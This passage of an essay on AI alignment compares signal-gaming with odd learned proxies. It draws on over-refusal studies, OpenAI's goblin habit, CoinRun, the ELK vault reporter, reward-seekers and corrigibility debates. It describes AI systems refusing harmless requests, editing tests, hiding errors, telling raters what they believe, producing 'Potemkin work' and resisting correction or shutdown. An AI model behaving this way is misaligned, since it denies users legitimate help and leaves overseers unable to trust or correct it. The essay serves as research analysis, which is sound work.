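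In this reply, Carlsmith accepts much of the second half of the hypothesis. He thinks odd proxies may be common without being catastrophic. He concedes that oddness makes a system's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down chances to seize power.

### Refusing the word instead of the harm

The most thoroughly measured odd proxy in language models affects which requests they refuse. Developers want assistants to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. That target is abstract because a rater sees the words of a request but not what the person will do with the answer. Harmful requests in training data tend to contain alarming words, so a system that reacted to the words would do nearly as well on that data as one that reacted to the harm.

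Researchers wrote XSTest and other early tests of over-refusal by hand, using safe requests that contained unsafe-looking words. XSTest and a later test, OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts, both showed that models refuse many harmless requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much individual words contribute. They took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Across eight models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing a word that their method had marked as unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points.

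Word choice therefore accounts for some, but not all, of these refusals. Deleting a suspicious phrase, such as "without getting caught", had a larger effect (4 to 50 points). Such a phrase is evidence about the user's intentions, so a model that reacts to it is reacting to more than the surface of the text.

The same caution applies to another of their results. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words by how far each one pushed a model's internal state towards refusal. They then added the ten highest-scoring words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to the end of twenty harmless requests that the model almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words. But in nearly every refusal, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may have misread the request, and refusal could be a sensible response to that misreading.

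Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied how training creates such errors. They took small models whose safety training had been removed and fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with refusals. A language model then rewrote each request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a question about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

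Before the training, one of the models refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. Afterwards it refused all of them. With ordinary harmless requests mixed into the training data, it still refused 71%. Looser rewrites, which left out the filing cabinet and mentioned only obtaining documents safely from an office, were still refused 45% of the time.

Every refusal in the training data was correct, but the data didn't show whether the model should refuse because of the theft or because of the office. Xue and colleagues tried to fix this by adding 248 contrast cases, which were harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, each with a helpful answer. They compared this with adding about 22,000 ordinary requests.

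| Test (same model) | Before training | With 22,000 ordinary requests | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A small number of well-chosen contrast cases reduced refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful far more than a large number of ordinary cases did, but the model still refused most of these requests. It also complied with harmful requests somewhat more often.

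The first row also suggests that resemblance to the training requests doesn't fully explain the refusals. A model that refuses school mathematics has learned something cruder than refusing requests that involve offices and filing cabinets, perhaps just a general tendency to refuse. Companies train on much more varied data, so the experiment shows how an odd proxy can arise, but not how bad the problem is in commercial systems.

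*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of openly available models, warns that measured refusal rates vary greatly with the design of the benchmark and the choice of judge. So comparisons within one study, like the synonym swaps, are more trustworthy than a single figure for how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### When a value and a style fit equally well

Refusal experiments show that models pick up surface features, but researchers control only some of the ambiguities in the data for those experiments. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test in which two explanations fit the evidence perfectly. They showed a model a series of choices by an imaginary user between two AI tools. The chosen tool always combined the same value with the same style. For instance, it might avoid harm and use formal language, while the rejected tool promoted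 justice and used informal language. They then swapped the styles and asked the model which tool the user would pick next.

A model that had generalized from the value would choose the tool that avoids harm, even though it was now the informal one. Across nine models, this happened 30% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Showing forty examples instead of five made no real difference. Explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure only to 33%, and asking them to reason first lowered it to 25%.

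These results suggest that language models have an inductive bias towards learning style rather than values when the training data don't distinguish the two. This is evidence against the hope that models will tend to learn a value if they already have a concept of it. The models did have the concepts, since they did well when the researchers told them which value each option expressed.

But neither answer in the test is wrong, because the user's past choices support both equally. The people who checked the questions knew which value the user held, so their high accuracy doesn't show that a person would have inferred it. The models were predicting someone else's choices from examples in a prompt, and training on such choices might have a different effect on what a model itself pursues. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the perfect overlap of value and style in their test a worst case, and all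 nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

In their results, different networks also leaned towards some of the same proxies, even though these proxies look odd to us. Pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time, whereas two models that each followed the value at random in 30% of cases would agree only 58% of the time. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that each model had its own ranking of alarming words, but that these rankings correlated with their main test model's at between 0.36 and 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One might have expected less overlap between training runs, since Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a second run of evolution would almost certainly not produce the same values.

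### Goblins and unpopular tastes

It can be hard to tell which kind of error has occurred, as an odd habit of OpenAI's models shows. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT‑5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, and later models used it even more.

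OpenAI traced the habit to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The company had trained this personality with a reward for a playful, nerdy style. An audit found that in 76.2% of the data sets, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

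Playfulness is an abstract target, and nobody at OpenAI wanted goblins. But the reward favoured them, so the training signal hadn't left that feature open. Within the Nerdy setting, the model was doing what raised its score.

The case looks more like an idiosyncratic proxy outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers during training. OpenAI suspects a loop in which developers reused the model's own goblin-filled answers as examples for later training. GPT‑5.5 never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned the creatures more than the model before it, so the error no longer depended on the original reward.

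Narrow training can have much broader effects than a verbal tic. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on something narrow, such as writing bad code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* starts from the observation that such models liked art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike, whether they had been trained on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking. The essay then reversed the experiment by training a model on unpopular tastes. It reports that this can also cause misalignment, and that a comparison with a similar set of popular tastes showed that the unpopularity was responsible.

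A model trained to like ugly music also became less trustworthy, which nobody training it for that taste would expect. The training examples didn't specify what character the model should have, and it developed one that they didn't call for. This supports the claim that training determines less about a model than it appears to. But the result fits Carlsmith's view better than Yudkowsky and Soares's, because the model seems to have drawn on a human stereotype that people with bad taste also have bad character. That inference is a strange one for a developer to have to anticipate, but people can recognize it once they see it.

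### From odd behaviour to odd goals

None of these experiments on language models shows a system pursuing an odd goal in the stronger sense, by predicting which actions will achieve it. A model that refuses when it sees certain words may only be reacting to a cue, like the beaver that plugs a hole when it hears water. To show that a model has a goal, researchers would have to find it doing something new to achieve that goal. For instance, a model with the goal of mentioning goblins might steer a conversation about tax towards folklore, but OpenAI reports no behaviour like this.

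The shield-collecting agent comes closer, since it kept seeking shields after they stopped being useful. But the game was a toy one, and the reward recorded apples directly, so the target the agent missed was visible in the training signal.

The second half of the hypothesis is therefore less well tested than the first. Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their grader. No study described here has tested for an odd proxy in a similar way, or compared otherwise similar systems whose developers aimed at different kinds of target.

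Idiosyncratic proxies are hard to test for, partly because a proxy could be almost anything and someone has to guess it before designing a test. By contrast, a researcher who suspects reward-seeking already knows what the system would be seeking. OpenAI could count its models' uses of the word "goblin" because users had complained about the models' manner and a researcher had noticed the word. Researchers would have no such clues to a goal that affects behaviour only in situations that have not yet come up.

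## Cases that do not fit the hypothesis

Under the hypothesis, visible targets lead to signal-gaming and abstract targets lead to idiosyncratic proxies, but the opposite pairings also occur. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of failure by how the system scores while it is misbehaving, which helps sort these cases. If the unintended behaviour still earns a high score, the signal rewards the wrong thing. If it earns a low score because the system is competently pursuing something else, the system has learned the wrong goal.

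| | Misbehaviour scores well (signal-gaming) | Misbehaviour scores badly (idiosyncratic proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible target** | Expected: coding models rewarded for passing tests edit the test files | Should be rare: a game agent rewarded for reaching a coin runs past it |
| **Abstract target** | Should be rare: a system trained to report the truth predicts what its judges will believe | Expected: an assistant trained to refuse harmful requests refuses harmless ones that contain alarming words |

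### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The coin is a visible target because the score depends directly on whether the agent reached it, not on a judge's opinion.

During training, the coin always sat beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

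Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions. A program that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary method, which looks better if the standard agent does poorly, but their finding agrees with the original one.

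Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to reach the wall or just to move right. They made the wall passable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, it went through and kept going. Their training method has two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

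Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and their agent then collected coins throughout the level. An agent in a maze game needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

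### How rare a contrast case can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when an agent can still pursue a proxy after training, even though the signal is always right. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a share α of training levels are contrast cases, in which pursuing the proxy can lower the agent's score. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 point on each contrast case, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible score. If it accepts any agent within ε of that score, it can accept this one when α ≤ ε.

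If contrast cases make up a larger share β of the levels after release, and the agent can lose more than C points on each of them by following the proxy, its average loss can exceed βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, a flaw that lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.01 points in training can lower it by more than 0.72 after release.

The theorem doesn't model inductive bias, so it shows only that training can accept such an agent. In experiments with three maze games, ordinary training did produce agents that pursued the proxy. In two of the games, this happened until the share of levels that were contrast cases reached about 10%, while in the third about 1% was enough to prevent it.

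Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and repeat them. These methods usually made rare contrast cases more common in training. In one maze game, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese even though only 1% of the original levels were contrast cases. In another game, one method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates of the best possible score were inaccurate.

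This approach requires a signal that scores contrast cases correctly, so it suits visible targets better than abstract ones.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the CoinRun agent had no way to cheat, since it could score only by reaching the coin, and that nothing in its training would have given it a concept of a grader. On this view, a near miss of a visible target leads to signal-gaming only if the system has some idea of what is scoring it and some way to affect the score. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the first half of the hypothesis depend on the system as well as the target.

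### What approval leaves open

The same gap can arise in a system that knows about graders. Suppose a company wants its advice assistant to maximize the user's immediate approval, which is close to a visible target. The would-be baker asks how to learn bookkeeping. The assistant could recommend an evening class or offer to go through the accounts with her every week. She might approve of both answers about equally, but they would have very different effects on her skills and on how much she relies on the assistant. Maximizing immediate approval leaves these and many other important variables unconstrained.

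An assistant that exactly follows the rule "choose the action with the highest expected approval" has only one option, unless there is a tie. But an assistant that narrowly misses this target might maximize approval plus 0.05 points for each future visit. If the class earns 8 points of approval and no visits, while the weekly sessions earn 7.9 points and fifty visits, this assistant values the class at 8 and the sessions at 10.4. It therefore chooses the sessions, giving up 0.1 points of approval to make the baker dependent on it. As in the three-feature example, training on single exchanges with strangers would never have penalized this preference.

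This preference is an idiosyncratic proxy, even though the company's target was approval. No experiment described here has found a similar preference in a language model, so the example shows only that this kind of error is possible.

### Two reporters with the same answers

Under the hypothesis, signal-gaming should be rare when the target is abstract. The main theoretical counterexample comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor takes a plan for operating the vault's machinery and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and the AI searches for plans that they would approve.

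Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and people would approve them because the video would look fine. But to predict that video, the predictor must have computed what would happen to the diamond or the camera. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

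The developers want true answers, but the training answers come from people who watch the video and see the plan, so truth is an abstract target. To keep those answers accurate, they use only plans simple enough for people to follow. Two very different reporters could then do equally well. A direct translator finds the calculations about the diamond and puts them into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe, and answers with that.

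| Situation | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer | Answer the judges accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, diamond safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Simple plan, obvious theft | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Complicated plan, theft hidden by tampering | Stolen | Safe | Safe |

Training contains only the situations in the first two rows. In the third row, the human simulator games the signal by giving a false answer that the judges would mark as correct, although the developers wanted the truth.

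More training examples of the same kind don't help select the direct translator. If people label every simple plan correctly, both reporters score perfectly no matter how many examples there are. If people mislabel 1% of the examples, the direct translator loses points on about 10 answers out of a thousand, or 10,000 out of a million. A perfect human simulator loses none because it reproduces the mistakes, so its advantage grows with more data.

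### Why different data may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues also consider data designed to separate the two reporters. One person could operate the vault, try to fool observers and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, but an observer checks only weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so the example is a contrast case that favours the direct translator.

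Training could instead produce a reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would catch any tampering a human operator could devise. It would still miss tampering that relied on facts about transistors that no human knew.

The developers could use AI assistants to teach people those facts, so that people could label more cases correctly. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than learning them in a form people can understand. The predictor could then contain information that its judges lack. Having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best might not help either, because that model might have no concept corresponding to "diamond".

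Training could also be designed to favour the direct translator when both reporters give the same answers. A penalty on complexity might do this, since the human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world in terms of atoms, translating its calculations into statements about diamonds could be even more complex. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward too, by using that state as a source of randomness to choose among the possibilities consistent with what a person sees.

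These counterexamples come from a method in which Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe any plausible case where it fails, however unlikely. They accept that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find when both score equally well. Their argument therefore shows that an abstract target can lead to signal-gaming, but not how often it will. The CUDA example is firmer evidence that the combination occurs, because the agent learned to hide errors from a simulated rater.

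### Playing to the raters' errors

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers behind the vault example, expects this kind of failure to be common in powerful AI. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she considers a neural network that developers use human feedback to train on many kinds of difficult work. They want it to be honest, helpful and harmless, which are abstract targets. But their raters have biases and gaps in their knowledge, so the network will sometimes score better by appearing to have these qualities than by having them. If it understands its situation well enough, she argues, training will teach it to work out what scores well and do that.

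Cold Takes' *Appendices* to her essay consider several remedies, including having better-informed people rate how the AI treats less-informed ones. For instance, the AI might answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat while people who know better score its honesty. This would discourage some deception, but a capable AI would know that developers can't keep supplying better-informed raters, so it could behave as though the best available raters were always watching. Even those raters make mistakes. If the medieval Catholic Church had trained an AI with its finest scholars as raters, complete honesty would still not have earned the highest score.

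Developers could also require the AI to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, but less well in economics or policy, where people often find bad arguments persuasive.

Cotra's discussion of varied training is the most relevant to the hypothesis. Variety helped in CoinRun because moving the coin created levels in which running right scored badly. But she argues that using a wide range of raters might not cancel out their individual biases, as developers might hope, because the AI could look for clues about who is rating it and adjust its answers, and because some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. Variety might even make matters worse, because across many unfamiliar tasks, working out what will score well works better than relying on fixed habits.

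A developer can vary the training episodes by moving a coin away from the right-hand wall, but can't create an episode in which satisfying whoever determines the score earns a bad score. Replacing a credulous rater with an expert removes the reward for lies that the expert can detect. The AI then has to satisfy the expert instead, and doing so still always earns a good score.

Cotra's argument assumes that training will find and strengthen this strategy. She says she would change her mind if there were evidence that training predictably fails to do so. For example, researchers might show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. Many such results in different domains would suggest that inductive bias can keep a capable system from pursuing its score. CoinRun comes close to this pattern, but its agent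 was far simpler than the AI she has in mind.

When Cotra wrote the essay in 2022, she thought existing models lacked the creativity and awareness to tailor their behavior to their raters in this way. The experiment that gave copies of OpenAI's o3 opposite beliefs about their grader has since shown that a model can act on such beliefs, but it doesn't show that a model trained for honesty by human raters will do so.

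### Too much shaping or too little

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might go wrong, explains the two kinds of error differently. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), he describes an AI with two learning processes. One updates its beliefs about the world, and the other uses reward to update what it wants. For example, a person might gain a belief by learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and a desire by trying a new activity and enjoying it.

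If training updates an AI too much, its desires come to fit the mistakes in the reward function. An AI rewarded for positive human feedback, for example, might eventually force people to give positive feedback. If training updates the AI too little, its desires depend on the order of its experiences, its inductive biases or even the random numbers used to start training.

Byrnes considers this dependence on history a minor danger compared with what happens when the AI applies its desires to an unfamiliar world. Suppose it wants "human flourishing" when the updates stop. A new technology might fit some of the things the AI associates with flourishing and conflict with others. A person would judge the technology by their own moral reactions. An AI without similar reactions might extend its concept of flourishing in a way people would find obviously wrong.

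If Byrnes is right, the amount of training matters as well as the target. The growth of o3's grader gap fits this view, but CoinRun fits it less well, because its agent trained for 200 million steps and still pursued the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, in one of their maze games, running ordinary training for substantially longer made it only slightly more robust. Longer training gives an agent more contrast cases only if the data already contains some, and it doesn't change their share of the data.

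Byrnes has in mind an AI that keeps learning as it meets new situations, so these results don't refute him. If the CoinRun agent had gone on learning in levels with randomly placed coins, it would have lost reward for every coin it missed, and its goal would probably have shifted towards getting the coin. The amount of training therefore matters partly because longer training can expose a system to more kinds of situation.

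Byrnes also does not think developers can simply stop training at the right moment. Stopping early would work if the AI learned the intended goal before it learned the errors in the reward function. Wentworth's argument about noisy data similarly depends on the intended goal being easier to learn than the rating process. But Byrnes doubts that "don't mislead people" is simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what others believe. He expects the AI to learn the second rule first, because people react when they notice that something has misled them, so stopping early would preserve the wrong rule. He is more hopeful about blocking some updates and allowing others, but offers no full solution.

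### A refined hypothesis

CoinRun and the human simulator suggest a different hypothesis, that the kind of error depends on which contrast cases training contained and on whether the system represents the signal itself. To represent the signal, a system must have an internal model of what determines its score, such as a grader's preferences, and use that model to choose what to do.

For any rival goal g, the first condition can be summarized as a margin:

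m(g) = d · (S_target − S_g),

where d is the share of training episodes in which the target and g favour different actions, and S_target and S_g are the average scores of those actions in those episodes. If m(g) is clearly positive, training works against the rival. If it is near zero, inductive bias largely decides which goal the system learns. If it is negative, training favours the rival.

The margin for running right in CoinRun was zero because the coin never moved. If 2% of levels are contrast cases and running right loses an average of 5 of the 10 points in those levels, the margin is 0.1. For the vault's reporter, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing. If people mislabel 1% of the examples, the human simulator's margin is −0.01, so training slightly favours the simulator.

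How far the error spreads depends on whether the system represents the training signal. A system that has only learned a trick that raises its score will repeat that trick, perhaps in places where it no longer works, while one that infers what its grader rewards can find new tricks.

| Case | Contrast cases in training | Does the system represent the signal? | Observed or expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
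| CoinRun, coin always at the end | None | No sign of it | Runs right |
| Agent that collects shields | Correct, but with small score gaps | No sign of it | Keeps collecting shields |
| Agent that installs CUDA | Favour hiding errors | No | Hides errors |
| Coding models that edit tests | Favour editing tests | Evidence that it does, especially in gpt-oss-120b | Edit tests and follow the grader's other preferences |
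| Vault reporter, some wrong labels | Favour predicting the judges | Yes, if it is a human simulator | Tells judges what they would believe |
| Refusal training without matched harmless requests | Few that separate harm from wording | Unknown | Refuses harmless requests |

The refined hypothesis accounts for the CoinRun and CUDA agents, which the original handles badly. The CoinRun agent had a visible target but no contrast cases. The CUDA agent had an abstract target, and its contrast cases favoured hiding errors. The CUDA agent also shows that a system can game a signal without representing it.

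The vault case is harder to explain if every label is correct. Both reporters then get the same score, so the margin is zero, and whether the reporter represents its judges is the same question as which reporter training produced. The outcome depends on inductive bias, and the refined hypothesis doesn't predict which reporter that bias favors.

The refusal experiments also fit the hypothesis imperfectly. The small model refused nearly all school mathematics problems even after training on thousands of ordinary requests, which should have taught it not to refuse everything. A few hundred matched requests worked much better. This suggests that how closely the contrast cases resemble the harmful examples, which the margin doesn't measure, can matter more than how many there are.

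Another difficulty is that contrast cases explain why OpenAI's goblin habit appeared in Nerdy answers, where the reward favoured it, but not why it spread to other answers.

The hypothesis could also be used to explain every failure after the fact. Someone who finds an odd goal can always say that training must have lacked the right contrast cases. To predict failures instead, researchers would have to name the rival goals, estimate their margins and check whether the system represents its grader before they see how it behaves in new situations.

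Under the refined hypothesis, the developers' target affects an assistant's errors only through its effects on training, such as which contrast cases the developers can find and whether their prompts describe the grader. If two companies used the same starting model, prompts, data and scores, the hypothesis would predict the same kinds of error in both assistants, even if one company wanted a score-seeker and the other an assistant that cared about its users.

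## Which near misses do more harm and which can be corrected

If developers can influence which kind of error they get, they need to know which kind is worse. That depends on whether they can predict the error, whether they can notice it, whether the system resists correction, and whether the harm grows as the system becomes more capable.

### Predicting the error

Signal-gaming usually has a predictable direction. A company that weights users' ratings heavily can expect flattery before it has trained anything, because people keep making the same kinds of mistakes when they rate answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls raters' errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable" in *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. A company can therefore ask a few people to find ways of raising the score without helping anyone,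 and prepare for what they find.

Testers won't find everything. When Williams and colleagues stopped their model from lying about bookings, a tester could have predicted that it would learn another way to please users, but probably not that it would talk them out of travelling.

When an AI learns an odd proxy for the intended goal, developers may not even know in which direction it will err. For example, it would have been hard to guess from a reward for playfulness that OpenAI's models would mention goblins so often. Yudkowsky argues that training corrects a false belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a goal that fits every training case.

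Signal-gaming also becomes harder to predict once training ends. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay by Mallen, considers a reward-seeker that learns its developers don't train it during deployment, so it has no reward to seek. It might behave as though it could still be in training, or fall back on other drives. It might also reflect on what it wants and reach a conclusion nobody foresaw.

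### Noticing the error

Mallen thinks developers would probably notice some reward-seekers early, because an AI that cares only about reward in the current episode has no reason to wait for a better opportunity in a later one and loses nothing it values if someone catches it later. In an earlier essay on these motivations, Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that uses this. Developers put the AI in an isolated container, truthfully offer it full control of its weights and training process, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. In theory, this kind of reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to release it.

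Developers can also keep some of their best scoring methods out of training and use them only for checking. If the AI scores much better in training than on these checks, it is probably gaming the signal. But the comparison might completely miss an odd proxy, such as the assistant's fondness for written plans.

Mallen adds several caveats. The AI may not believe the offer. Misbehaviour shows that something is wrong but not which motive is responsible. A deployment-influence seeker, which wants to be the version the company uses, would refuse the offer because accepting would expose it.

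Screening out the AIs that fail the test also changes the mix of those that remain. If a company trains 100 versions of its assistant and the test exposes 90% of the reward-seekers but no others, screening leaves 10% of the reward-seekers and all of the other versions.

| | Reward-seekers | Deployment-influence seekers | Well-motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good motives rare, before the test | 85% | 10% | 5% |
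| After the test | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Good motives common, before the test | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| After the test | 13% | 22% | 65% |

In both cases, the company is more likely to end up with a well-motivated assistant. But if good motives were rare to begin with, the largest remaining group is the one the test can't detect. These invented figures also assume the company only discards versions. If it trains against the test, the AI may simply learn not to believe the offer.

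Mallen expects competition to push companies with a visibly misaligned AI to release it anyway or train away the warning signs, because otherwise they would fall behind their rivals. He therefore warns that reward-seeking is not solved just because developers can notice it.

Even developers who know that their AI games its scores may not know which pieces of its work are bad. For example, an AI that does safety research well only where someone can check it might produce a convincing report with a serious flaw in the part nobody can verify. Mallen calls this "Potemkin work". He considers it a substantial risk already, and thinks it would hurt safety research more than capabilities research, which developers can check more easily with experiments.

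Developers easily notice an odd proxy that affects everyday answers, but they may not hear of a rarer one until someone like the widower who received a timetable reports it.

### Why a small error might be forgivable

Noticing an error helps only if developers can fix it. An AI that pursues goals may have a reason to object to retraining, since retraining could replace those goals. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it helps people correct it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

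Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that an AI's reason for accepting correction determines whether it will still accept correction when it is slightly wrong. One kind of AI acts on its overseer's present preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. It switches off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to. Another kind shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only to promote them. Christiano writes that even a slight difference between its values and the overseer's would "turn the agent and the overseer into adversaries".

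The same small error can have very different effects, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI that follows present preferences estimates that its overseer would rate switching off at 10 and carrying on at −10. Even if each estimate is wrong by 3 points, switching off still scores far higher. Now suppose an AI has slightly wrong long-term values, and by those values the future is worth 100 if it keeps them and 97 if the overseer corrects them. The 3-point difference gives the AI a reason to resist correction, provided that resisting has little downside and is likely to succeed.

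Christiano thinks the preferences that matter most here are easy to predict. An AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of people to know that its overseer would object to being deliberately misled. A more capable AI should also make fewer mistakes of this kind.

Christiano adds that such an AI would help reduce its own errors. Even if it understands the overseer's preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want it to understand them better. It would also want any AI it builds to share the overseer's preferences instead of its own flawed version of them. Christiano calls the range of starting points that lead to this result a broad basin of attraction. He compares developing such systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, instead of a balance beam.

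The overseer's present preferences resemble approval at that moment, which is fairly visible to the training signal, while long-term values are abstract. Christiano's argument therefore seems to favour more visible targets, but it doesn't extend to recorded ratings, the most visible target. His AI estimates how happy the overseer would be with an action, and an overseer who heard about a plan to alter the ratings database would reject it. An AI whose goal is a high recorded rating has no such reason to avoid altering the database.

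Christiano says that his argument is informal and that some small changes to an AI would still lead it away from corrigibility. The argument applies mainly to situations like those in training. In other situations, an AI that learned to be corrigible could fail as any learned system can, and he suggests training it on deliberately difficult cases to reduce that risk.

### Corrected towards what?

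A self-correcting system corrects itself only towards the target it actually has. Suppose a company wants its assistant to care about users' flourishing, but the assistant learns to care about their cheerfulness. It will correct its mistakes about what makes people cheerful, but not the substitution of cheerfulness for flourishing, because that isn't a mistake by its own standard. It may also resist developers who try to correct the substitution.

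An AI that aims at its overseer's present preferences can have the same problem. If it has learned to treat whoever types at a certain computer as its overseer, it will follow an intruder at that computer and ignore the real overseer's phone call. Learning more about the intruder's preferences won't correct this mistake. The basin of attraction therefore covers errors that leave the AI willing to accept correction from the right people, but not errors about who those people are or what counts as correction.

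Yudkowsky doubts that a highly capable AI would remain willing to be corrected. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. An AI with the goal of fetching coffee, for example, can't fetch it once it is off. He says that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to make them do so. He compares training an AI to accept correction with teaching a system that understands arithmetic to treat 222 + 222 as 555. The exception might survive in training but would probably break on unfamiliar problems.

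Christiano responded to an earlier version of this worry in 2017. He expected corrigibility to shape how an AI reasons, not to be a separate principle that the AI might later reconsider. He also thought that near-future systems' ability to predict an overseer's objections would be evidence about their successors. Yudkowsky replies in effect that this evidence may mislead, because some reasons to resist might occur only to a much more capable AI.

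### The overseer's own errors

Human overseers can be wrong about values too. Wei Dai (2022) notes in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that they may give too much weight to a fashionable ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral views, or misjudge which of the new experiences that AI makes possible are safe. A perfectly corrigible AI would help them act on these mistakes.

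Dai concludes that calling such an AI safe seems to require the further assumption that people and AI together would move from distorted values towards correct ones. But if human values do have a broad basin of attraction, an AI that had directly learned slightly wrong values might also recover, which would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility. Dai leaves open whether the basin exists and how sure developers should be before relying on it.

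One commenter on Dai's essay guesses that the basin is thick in some directions and thin in others, so people would have to be careful, perhaps by building an AI that checks its own reasoning about values for mistakes roughly as people do. Another argues that a corrigible AI at least avoids making today's mistakes permanent, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess about human values might lock in that guess. Dai isn't convinced, because overseers who won't listen to criticism could make their mistakes permanent with a corrigible AI's help, while developers might notice that attitude by inspecting what a value-learning AI had learned from those overseers.

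The second commenter has identified a real difference, though Dai is right that it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. People sometimes change their minds about values by arguing with one another. A corrigible AI leaves them able to act on their new views, which an AI that resists correction may prevent.

### Correctability as the only target

If other goals give an AI reasons to resist correction, developers could try to leave those goals out. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Under this proposal, an advice company's assistant would help users because the people in charge had told it to, and the company wouldn't train it to value users' welfare for its own sake.

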